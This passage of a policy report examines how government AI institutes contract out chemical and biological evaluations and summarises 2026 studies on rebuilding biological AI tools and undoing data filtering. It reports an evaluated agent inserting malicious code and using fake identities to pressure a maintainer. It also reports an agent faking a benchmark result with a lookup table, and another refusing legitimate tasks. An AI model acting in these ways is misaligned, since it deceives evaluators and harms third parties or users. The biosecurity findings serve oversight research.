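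One of the holders is Signature Science, a scientific consulting firm in Texas. Its agreement is almost certainly one of the August awards, since it has the same $3 million limit and subject. Some accounts date it to October because the firm announced its selection on 21 October (Signature Science, 2025).

The agreements are basic ordering agreements, which set the terms on which a government agency may buy something later but do not commit it to buy anything. When CAISI wants a benchmark, it can issue an order under those terms.

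The $3 million is therefore a maximum, not a payment. It is also unclear whether the organisations share it. GovernmentContracts.us' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) reproduces an award notice with a single "total agreement ceiling value" of $3 million for all the agreements. The agreements last one year, and NIST can extend them for four more. If the limit is shared, it would allow an average of $600,000 a year across all the organisations over the full five years.

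But Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a federal contracts database entry, lists a $3 million ceiling for SecureBio's agreement alone. If each holder had its own $3 million limit, four holders could receive up to $12 million over five years, more than CAISI's annual budget. By about December 2025, NIST had committed $331,800 to SecureBio.

The figure of four agreements is a guess based on their contract numbers. The number on the award notice NIST posted ends in 1 and SecureBio's ends in 4, so there are at least four if NIST numbered them in order. This report identifies only two holders, Signature Science and SecureBio.

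Little is public about the benchmarks. Signature Science expected CAISI to test both general-purpose models and specialised chemical or biological ones, but it did not describe any particular benchmark. The firm also sells laboratory uplift studies and red-teaming that covers harm to people, livestock and crops, but CAISI's agreement is for benchmarks and is not evidence that it has bought these other services.

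### SecureBio's work with CAISI

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, has both worked for CAISI and advised it. In *SecureBio AI*, a review of 2025, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported that their team had briefed CAISI staff who work on biological standards. The team had also spoken to an advisory committee of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office later linked to the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

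It is unclear whether either institute has run SecureBio's tests. Mueller and Donoughe mentioned a research and development contract with CAISI but none with AISI. They did not say what SecureBio would deliver, so CAISI could have bought new benchmarks, a licence for existing ones, or advice on how to use them.

SecureBio's best-documented customers are AI developers. In ABC-Bench, one of its newer tests, AI agents must design DNA fragments that join correctly, redesign them to avoid DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and write code for a laboratory robot. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model it tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks, and major developers already use the test before releasing models. SecureBio did not mention either government institute as a user.

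### Who does each job

The table combines these contracts with the cases described earlier. "Not documented" means that the public evidence here contains no example of the work, though someone may still do it.

| Job | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the threat | AISI staff, with advice from government experts | CAISI staff, with other agencies |
| Writing questions and rubrics | AISI staff and suppliers, including Deloitte | Outside organisations |
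| Providing expert baselines | Deloitte | The creators of LAB-Bench, in 2024 |
| Recruiting participants for uplift studies | Prolific | Not documented |
| Running the models | AISI staff | Institute staff in 2024, and Scale AI for DualChem |
| Wet-lab work | Imperial College Projects and other outside laboratories | Not documented |
| Grading | AISI's autograders and Deloitte's experts | Automatic scoring for multiple-choice tests |
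| Interpreting results | AISI staff | Institute staff in 2024, and Scale AI for DualChem |
| Briefing officials | AISI staff | CAISI staff |

Some of these entries rest on job descriptions, which describe planned work. The virologist the AI Security Institute (AISI) sought in August 2026 would design evaluations and scoring rubrics, consider how often a test might give a false alarm or miss a danger, and brief senior officials. The engineering lead AISI advertised for in September would build the systems its researchers use to run tests. The Deloitte contract fits this division, because AISI promised "detailed guidance" for everything Deloitte delivered.

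Deloitte's second contract covers writing questions, providing the expert baseline and marking answers, and these jobs can interfere with one another. If the people who write the questions also take the test, they will score far better than other specialists would, and models will look weak by comparison. A marker who wrote the official answer may also be slow to accept a different one that works. AISI could avoid both problems by requiring Deloitte to use separate people for each job, but the published notices are not detailed enough to show whether it does.

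### Reasons to keep a job inside

The strongest reason for AISI to have its own biology expertise is control over what the test contains. AISI keeps its questions private, but a supplier knows the ones it writes. A supplier that decides which capabilities matter might also favour those it already knows how to test. AISI can correct for this only if its own staff know enough biology to reject a poor question.

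Secrecy is a limited reason for keeping work in-house, since contractors' staff can hold security clearances, but each extra organisation that handles a secret adds to the risk of a leak. A contractor can also do useful work without learning the secret part. AISI told bidders in 2024 that all its biological evaluation research would be based on "peaceful applications of biology", so a contractor could write a task about a harmless virus without knowing which dangerous procedure AISI had in mind.

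Staff also provide continuity. FutureHouse's contract lasted eight weeks, according to DSIT (2024), and Gryphon's lasted 12. Deloitte's second contract was for a year, with a possible six-month extension, so it would have ended by about August 2026. AISI needs to repeat its tests on each new model, but the contractors who know why a question has a particular answer may move to other work when their contract ends. This advantage depends on keeping staff, which CAISI in particular has struggled to do.

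### Reasons to buy it

The clearest reason to hire a supplier is that it has rare skills. DSIT twice stated that only one organisation could do the work it wanted, and its later competitions for chemical and biological benchmarks attracted four bids and then three. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for work on cyber attacks and autonomous AI. That contract's higher value probably attracted some of the extra bidders, but the difference also suggests that few firms can test models for chemical and biological risks.

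AISI also needs some specialists and laboratories only occasionally. It makes little sense to permanently employ a coronavirus expert and a peptide chemist if each will answer only ten questions. An uplift trial needs benches, equipment, safety approvals and supervisors for a few weeks or months, and a university already has them.

Speed is a less consistent advantage of using contractors. DSIT selected Gryphon in mid-December 2023 and the firm started a month later. Deloitte's second contract took almost six months from the invitation to bid in August 2024 to the signature in February 2025. In that time AI companies can release several new models. The US process took nearly four months, after a deadline moved from 9 May (NIST, 2025) to 17 June. Basic ordering agreements should make later purchases faster, because CAISI has already chosen the organisations and settled the main terms.

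The notices contain too little information to compare the cost of contractors with that of staff. At Gryphon's weekly rate, a year's work would have cost about $2.2 million, enough to employ more than ten of AISI's highest-paid scientists. But Gryphon may have supplied a large team, and AISI had to pay it for only 12 weeks.

### When one firm works for both sides

A contractor that also earns money from AI companies is not the neutral tester that the Frontier AI Taskforce wanted in 2023, even if its staff are careful and honest.

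SecureBio is the clearest documented case of a contractor working for both government and AI developers. Mueller and Donoughe wrote that in 2025 it ran evaluations for frontier developers, some before release, and licensed its tests to several of them. It held its CAISI contract at the same time. Its income also included a multi-year philanthropic grant.

Signature Science may be in a similar position, since it offers red-teaming in collaboration with developers, although it has not named any as clients. Scale AI, which ran the DualChem tests, also has AI developers as customers. None of this is evidence that any of the three has changed a result to please a customer.

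Besides going easy on a customer, a firm that helps make a model safer and then helps test it may overlook the same dangers both times. SecureBio gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics so they could remove related material from their training data, and Mueller and Donoughe reported that this work fed into several frontier models. It probably made those models safer. But suppose a firm lists 80 baking topics for a developer to remove, and later writes a government test from the same list. The model would fail almost every question, even if it could still explain 20 topics the firm had overlooked. A test written by other bakers might include some of those 20.

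If CAISI used a benchmark that SecureBio had already licensed to the developer, it would mostly be checking the developer's own score. That could catch an error or a false claim, but it would be a poor way to find dangers the benchmark did not cover. The developer could also have tuned its model to the questions.

Contractors could also be biased towards overstating the risk. Organisations that specialise in biological risk attract more money and attention when the risk looks serious, so they have some reason to write tests that produce alarming results. A government team has this incentive too, since its budget depends on ministers believing the work matters.

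Banning firms with developer clients would remove these conflicts, but few firms bid for the work, so governments would probably lose a large share of the available experts. They would also lose what those experts learn from testing unreleased models for several companies. It would be more reasonable to manage the conflicts, for example by requiring suppliers to disclose their clients, using different staff for each customer, and not telling markers which model produced the answers.

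Little is known about whether the institutes apply conflict-of-interest rules to their contractors. The taskforce promised in 2023 that all its appointments would comply with DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy, but that promise covered people who joined the taskforce, not its suppliers' staff. The UK award notices contain no conflict-of-interest terms, and neither does SecureBio's account of its work. The full contracts may well include them. The public notice for Deloitte's second contract, for example, contains only an excerpt of the detailed requirements, which DSIT put on a separate procurement website.

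AISI's division of labour gives it some protection, because a supplier that writes questions but does not run the models cannot choose which results to report. AISI can also add its own questions that no supplier has seen. CAISI had less protection with DualChem because Scale developed the benchmark, ran it and announced the findings.

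## Institutes in other countries and the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a developer to give access to a model for testing, which AISI and CAISI cannot do. The Commission's AI Office, established in 2024, enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The office is hiring its own specialists, but contractors do most of its documented chemical and biological work.

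### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter duties on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk". One such risk is that a model makes it easier to produce or misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials.

The office's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can require a developer to produce documents and other information about its compliance. If the answer is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's tender notice for technical help, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk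 or restrict the model's availability. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One group of requests covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received them, and it is unclear whether any question concerned chemistry or biology.

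The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These might let it use secret biology questions without showing them to a developer. The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the plan but gave no details. It does not appear to have published chemical or biological evaluation results for any model.

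### The CBRN contract

In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of technical assistance on AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six lots cover particular risks: CBRN, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software and cloud support to test AI agents. The CBRN lot was reportedly worth about €1.8 million.

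A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as its partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work will last three years. The Commission's notice asked contractors to:

- hold workshops with the AI Office on how harm might happen, and set thresholds for concern;
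- develop new tests that only the Commission can use;
- fit existing public tests into the same framework;
- write a standard procedure and a template for reporting results;
- carry out red-teaming and human uplift studies on request;
- brief the office on new models, methods and incidents.

The budget is small for that list. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so one study of that size would use most of the money. The consortium will probably rely mainly on computer-based tests and perhaps smaller uplift studies.

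SecureBio will supply existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, develop new ones to fill gaps, and measure how human experts perform. SecureBio (2026) described this as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after the one from CAISI. The US and the EU therefore share a supplier, which also licenses tests to AI developers. The new private tests will probably be the most valuable part of the contract because developers will not have seen them.

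In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators that developers use to meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should know the subject they are testing and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A specialist firm that earns money from several developers might struggle to meet the financial criterion. It is unclear whether the office applies the same criteria to its own contractors.

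A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will discuss evaluators who work inside a company for a long period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how to judge evaluators whose earlier work is confidential. This is a particular problem in biology, where the most relevant experience may be the hardest to show a regulator.

### Specialists inside the office

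The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's members had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". The Commission didn't give the number with backgrounds in chemistry or biology. AISI's Chem-Bio team has about 20 people, about half as many as the EU's safety unit.

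At least one person in the unit has relevant experience. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that Friederike Grosse-Holz, co-author of AISI's guide to writing question sets, had joined from the UK institute. It also described difficulty filling senior posts, including head of the safety unit.

The EU AI Office expects to hire about 40 more people for enforcement in 2027, if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten kinds of technology specialist. One is an expert in a particular area of risk, which could be CBRN, cyber attacks, loss of control or manipulation. The office could therefore fill all 40 posts without hiring a biologist or a chemist.

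Contracts last one year at first and can run for up to six. Applicants must be EU citizens, but the eligibility conditions do not include the security clearance that AISI requires for its virologist. This opens the jobs to more scientists but suggests that the people hired will not routinely handle secret information about weapons. The Commission would probably have to get that information from member states, which remain responsible for their own national security.

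### National institutes

*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists AI institutes in the UK, the US, Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. These institutes may not all have a chemical and biological team. In the table, "not documented" again means only that the public evidence contains no example, here of a team, a published test or a partner agency.

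| Country | Status of its institute | Chemical and biological testing |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Helped lead two joint international exercises | Not documented |
| South Korea | Took part in the same exercises | Not documented |
| Singapore | Helped lead the same exercises | Not documented |
| Canada | Took part, and has an agreement with Australia | Not documented |
| Australia | Still under construction in May 2026 | Not documented |
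| India | Outside the international network | Not documented |
| France | Combines four existing organisations | Not documented |
| Germany | First phase began in 2026 | Proposed by outside experts |
| China | No institute on Wählisch's list | Not documented |

This is weak evidence that such testing does not exist. Most of these accounts describe international exercises on other subjects or general promises to cooperate. A defence laboratory in Japan, France or China could test models for weapons risks without appearing in any of them.

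France's institute draws on organisations that specialise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. None is an obvious source of expertise on pathogens or toxic chemicals, so France would probably need to involve another public body.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). In the first phase, the institute relies on the federal cybersecurity agency and the Federal Network Agency, a regulator. According to Invest in Berlin, the city's business promotion site, the early work covers cyber risks and, increasingly, loss of control. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, found that outside proposals for the permanent institute included CBRN risks, but the government had not settled the institute's remit. They suggested that it should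 also examine specialised models, such as those trained on genomes, that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) published a report on biotechnology, AI and the spread of biological weapons in August 2026, after a public hearing with experts in July, according to TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026). This work gives Germany policy analysis of the risk, but no way to test a new model for it.

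### What the international network has tested

Ten of the institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until recently as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India and China are not members.

The network has published three joint exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the second, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third was on AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across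 domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

There appears to be no official explanation for the absence of weapons biology, but several reasons are likely. AISI described the aim of the third exercise as improving the science of agent testing and developing common practices. Members can compare methods just as well on fraud as on pathogens, and a leaked question about fraud would be much less dangerous. Fraud also affects every member country, whereas few members are known to have specialists who could write or mark a question about weapons.

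Secrecy is probably another obstacle. Institutes can share a test that draws on classified knowledge only with governments cleared to receive it, and the network's members have very different security ties. Australia and Canada, for example, are in the Five Eyes alliance with the UK and the US, but Japan, France and Kenya are not.

The network could still work together on harmless biology. For example, it could run LAB-Bench, the public benchmark that the US institute used in 2024, in several countries and publish the results. These would reveal little about weapons, but they would show whether members get the same score from the same model. Members would need to know that before they could trust each other's results on anything more dangerous.

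### AISI's agreements with Australia and Germany

AISI has also made agreements with individual countries. On 25 May 2026 the UK and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding under which their institutes will share information about AI capabilities, research new risks together and develop good practice for testing. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions cyber attacks several times and raises the possibility of staff exchanges, but it does not mention chemistry or biology. Neither does the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

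Later that year, the UK and Germany issued a joint statement promising to share good practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. The text reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* again names only one specific danger, cybersecurity.

Both agreements are broad enough to include chemical and biological work. Australia may already be among the allied governments that receive the Chem-Bio team's findings, and its membership of Five Eyes would make it easier to share classified ones. Germany would probably need separate arrangements for classified findings.

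### Build a team or rely on allies?

The argument for relying on allies is that countries are mostly worried about the same models. A chatbot that can teach a novice in Manchester to grow a virus can probably teach one in Melbourne. It would be wasteful for ten governments to pay for the same test, especially when so few people have the expertise to write it. Wählisch also warns that a poor division of labour could produce competing assessments and confusion about who must respond to a threat.

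Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 an AI agent that AISI was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. AISI had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. A new institute with less experience than AISI could make the same mistake, and it would be more alarming if an agent ordered real biological materials.

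Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants the country to have its own institute, but one that builds on the evaluation work of the British and American institutes. It also recommends close coordination with the AI Office (Bitkom, 2026).

The argument for building a team is that an ally may stop sharing results. Pralle and colleagues wrote that until Germany has its own capacity, it will depend substantially on what foreign institutes are willing to tell it. This concern is realistic because CAISI has already had to stop publishing its model assessments, and AISI's public results do not name the models. An allied government may get more information in private, but it has no right to it.

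A second team can also catch what the first one missed. If two teams each have a 20 per cent chance of overlooking a dangerous capability, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A small state would get little of this benefit by buying a copy of an ally's test, because the copy would tend to miss the same things.

Getting access to models would be difficult for many new teams. Developers already deal with AISI, CAISI and the AI Office, and may not want to give an unreleased model to a dozen more governments. Pralle and colleagues noted that Germany has a further problem because companies may fear that the Federal Network Agency, which helps run the institute, could use what they share voluntarily to ask the Commission to take action against them. They recommended that neither of the institute's parent agencies have access to developers'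 confidential information.

For most small states, a few specialists would be a better investment than a full testing team. They could question an ally's findings, ask for missing figures such as a control group's success rate, and advise ministers on what a result means for their own country. They could also run tests that larger allies are likely to neglect, such as checking whether a model that refuses a dangerous biology question in English will answer it in Danish. The network's language exercise has given members some practice at such testing.

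EU members have another reason to pool their efforts. If Danish specialists found a serious weakness, they could report it to the AI Office, which can investigate and ask the developer to fix it. Australia and Singapore would have to persuade the company themselves or ask a larger ally to help.

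## Testing specialised biological models in 2026, and the new AI Biosecurity Lab

In December 2025 AISI wrote that it "primarily" tested general-purpose language models, and all the chemical and biological scores it published that month came from such models. On 26 October 2026 it released two studies of specialised biological AI models.

One reason for the wider scope is that most of these models have public weights, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) pointed out. They are also smaller than the leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. A company can monitor what people ask its chatbot and close suspicious accounts, but nobody can monitor how a stranger uses a downloaded model.

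Language models have also become better at operating specialised software. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) treated language models and biological design tools as separate classes of risk. Testing them separately was reasonable while the design tools needed a skilled user. AI agents may reduce the skill needed, but RAND noted that few tests examine whether an agent can choose and run a suitable biological tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that testers could miss some capabilities if they examined the agent and the tool separately.

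A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, might also modify a biological model or build a new one. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argued that the skills agents use to help develop language models carry over to developing biological ones, since both are machine-learning engineering. A test of a biological model as released may therefore understate what someone with a good coding agent could get from it.

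The UK think tank CLTR had earlier advised the government to study biological tools before regulating them, because nobody understood the risks or possible safeguards well enough to write suitable rules. Both of AISI's October studies are research of this kind on safeguards, which AISI also wanted its new biological-models scientist to investigate. CAISI lists biomolecular design among its subjects but appears to have published no comparable results.

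### Two ways to restrict a biological model

Under managed access, a developer keeps a model private and lets only approved people use it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed a tiered system based on each tool's risk, with criteria for judging whether users are legitimate and methods for verifying their identity. According to NTI, managed access also gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use the tool.

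In data filtering, a developer removes hazardous data before training and then releases the weights to everyone. Developers hope that a model trained without data on dangerous viruses will be bad at working with them. Filtering is convenient because it requires nothing of users, and AISI noted that developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing weights.

AISI's two studies tested how easily outsiders could defeat managed access by rebuilding the model without permission, and defeat filtering by restoring the missing knowledge.

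### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

AISI worked with SecureBio on the study that bears on managed access, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). *ReproBAIT* gave coding agents the training data for a published biological tool and either the abstract or the full text of the scientific paper about it. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access, and could use any design for its version of the tool.

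The researchers tested four agents: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each agent made three attempts at each of three tools with each amount of information, for a total of 72 attempts. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused.

They scored one function of each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score. For example, if the original scored 50 and the rebuilt tool 45, the rebuilt tool would get 90 per cent.

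| Tool | Function tested | Agents' average scores with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source molecular design tool | Proposing chemically valid molecules | 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Proposing a protein sequence to fit a given shape | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generating new protein shapes | 0% to 23%, excluding GPT-5.6 Sol | $31.24 |

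The costs cover the language model and the computing, averaged over both information conditions. Muthupandiyan and colleagues contrasted them with an earlier effort by dozens of academics to retrain AlphaFold2, a leading model for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold2 is a much bigger job than the two simpler tools here, so the comparison shows the direction of change better than the size of that change.

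An agent could score above 100 per cent without building a better tool than the original developers had. The agents knew which measure would decide their score and concentrated on it, whereas the developers wanted software that was useful in many ways.

RFdiffusion3 was the most complex of the three, and no agent clearly reproduced even the single function tested. An automatic score alone would have overstated the abilities of two agents. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged close to 100 per cent, but the researchers compared its output with a public database and found that it had only returned known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60 per cent in its two best attempts, but almost all the proteins it generated lacked beta sheets, a common structural feature that appeared in 98 of 100 proteins from the original model.

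This failure is only mildly reassuring, because the time limit may have made the task impossible for anyone, and a determined group could spend longer. RFdiffusion3's own published training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same hardware.

### How much the agents already knew

An agent might do well because its training data covered the tool. ProteinMPNN's paper and code, for example, have been public since 2022, so a language model may have been trained on both. A second language model reviewed the records of all 72 attempts and flagged 24 for signs that the agent had recalled details it had not been given. Seventeen of the 24 involved ProteinMPNN.

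Possible recall of the original code matters most in the attempts with only an abstract, because matching a tool from a one-paragraph description would be remarkable. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101 per cent on ProteinMPNN under that condition, while the tool's own training code, which was not adjusted for such a short run, reached 89 per cent in the same 12 hours. Opus 5's code in those attempts also had the most exact overlap with the original, at an average of 6.3 per cent, so it may have been working partly from memory.

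The full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score across the four agents from 84.5 to 92.2 per cent. It made almost no difference for the molecular design tool, where scores were already close to the maximum. The RFdiffusion3 results varied too much between attempts to show any effect. A developer who publishes only a paper's abstract may therefore gain less protection than expected, although the evidence comes mainly from one tool that the agents may have memorised.

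### What this means for managed access

The closed-source tool is the best test of managed access, because its developers described it in a paper but never released the code. All four agents matched it. However, the tool was the simplest of the three, and the test was easy because a "valid" molecule only has to obey the rules of chemistry and need not do anything useful. Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked that the agents' molecules were varied and mostly new, but not whether any had a biological effect.

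The researchers also supplied the data. Someone copying a restricted tool would have to find that data themselves, and might fail if the developer had trained the tool on data from private experiments. Managed access still offers real protection in that case, but much less for a small tool that was trained on public data and described in a detailed paper.

Refusals by coding agents would not close this gap. Fable 5's refusals show that a developer can stop an agent from attempting such work, though the tasks it refused were legitimate. But Kimi K3, which averaged 92 per cent on ProteinMPNN when given the full paper, has public weights, so its users can remove any refusals.

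GovAI recommended managed access for powerful biological models with dangerous uses because coding agents can help people undo data filtering. *ReproBAIT* suggests that the same agents can also weaken managed access. GovAI's recommendation still makes sense because rebuilding a complex model is harder than adapting a freely available one. But developers who follow this advice will also have to think about what they publish.

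### Removing viruses from the training data

AISI's other study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), used ESM-2, a popular family of models that learn from protein sequences. The models learn by predicting hidden parts of a sequence, as a reader might guess the missing letter in "bre_d".

Developers had already filtered viral data from the training data of two prominent biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open. It is hard to judge how well this worked on Evo 2, because nobody has an unfiltered copy to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own models from scratch, with and without filtering. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed the proteins of viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 per cent of the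 data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8 per cent.

The filtered models were worse at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. The larger ones were also worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds. On other proteins they did about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better at the folding task. AISI called the filter effective and selective because of these results.

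The effect grew with the size of the model. On mutation prediction, the researchers scored how closely a model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, with 1 being a perfect match. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196. With all viral proteins removed from training, it rose by only 0.071, or 36 per cent as much, though the plausible range is 13 to 60 per cent. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones.

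The effects also varied widely between virus families, which an average over all viruses does not show. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the drop in performance on the guessing task. The unfiltered models performed best on that family, so there was more room for performance to fall. For some other families, the effect on mutation prediction was small or too uncertain to measure.

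### Putting the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. This restored nearly all the lost performance and slightly reduced performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model cost less than $80 in rented computing.

The cost rose with the size of the model, and the researchers suggested that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. That seems some way off, because the cost rose roughly in line with size between their two largest models. If that continued, a model ten times larger would still need only hundreds of dollars of computing, or perhaps a little over a thousand. That cost would not stop a serious group, and finding someone with the right skills would probably be harder.

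The study has several limitations. The researchers trained each model only once, for less time than the original ESM-2, and tested only one family of models, which is relatively weak on viruses. Longer training would probably have made the filter's effect bigger. They counted the cost of computing but not of collecting the data, which they considered reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public. They measured skill with viral proteins in general, not the ability to cause harm, and no accepted test connects the two. They did not release the models, the filtered data or the fine-tuning code, because the findings could help somebody undo a filter.

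### Why language models looked safer

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier study by AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, was much more encouraging. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of language models. The filtered models did badly on questions about biological threats but were otherwise unaffected. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text. Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (University of Oxford, 2025).

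Anthropic reported a smaller effect that month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's training data and cut its advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, while keeping its useful abilities.

Language models and protein models differ less than they first appear to, because both filters are cheap to reverse for somebody who has the right data and knows how to use it. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with other safeguards, some of which an attacker can undo in a few hundred steps, and by that standard 10,000 steps is impressive. But Maiwald and colleagues estimated that those 10,000 steps would now cost less than $100. The data is probably easier to get for a protein model, because viral sequences are in public databases in a standard format, whereas an attacker would have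 to collect and select useful text about biological threats.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had already cast doubt on data filtering for biological models. Their BioRiskEval framework tests how well a model handles viral sequences, predicts the effects of mutations and predicts virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes). They found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that filtered models might still contain some dangerous signals even without fine-tuning. Wei, Siegel and Henderson's later *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* used Evo 2 as its example of a model that anyone can download and modify. AISI's study supports the main warning and adds the unfiltered models needed to measure how much filtering had achieved.

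The two groups' findings differ on how far knowledge spreads between viruses. Wei and colleagues reported that restored knowledge generalised more broadly on the sequence task. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some virus families had little effect on the model's skill with others, which suggests it learned about each family mostly from that family's own data. The groups used different models and tests, so both could be right. If AISI's result holds more widely, restricting data on a few dangerous families could limit what models learn about them without harming other research.

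Both of AISI's studies therefore point towards controls on data. But governments cannot withdraw sequences that thousands of laboratories have already copied, so controls would work mainly on data that scientists have not yet produced. Those scientists would need a good reason to accept controls, because sharing data quickly helps to fight epidemics.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Filtering also hinders defenders, because a model that is bad at viral proteins is a poor tool for designing vaccines. A government that wants to use AI against disease therefore needs some models that are strong in virology. Two days before AISI published its studies, the UK government announced a new organisation to do this defensive work.

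The AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money. It is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which also includes £65 million for biological surveillance and for medical countermeasures against the most worrying pathogens, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

The government's description, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, sets two initial tasks: detecting new biological threats earlier, and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes to add philanthropic money later. Four companies have promised help:

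- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, along with access to models and technical support.
- Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and look to provide access to its models.
- Basecamp Research, a London company, will provide its biological AI models and expertise.

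The credits pay for use of the companies' own models, so the lab cannot spend them on scientists or equipment. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* obscured this by reporting in its summary that £200 million "will be invested" in the lab.

Dstl, the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency are partners in the wider initiative. The lab will also work with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies and inform the regulation of medicines designed with AI. The government has not said what each agency will contribute. Dstl could presumably offer its secure laboratories and knowledge of dangerous agents, and the other two could contribute their surveillance of disease in people and animals.

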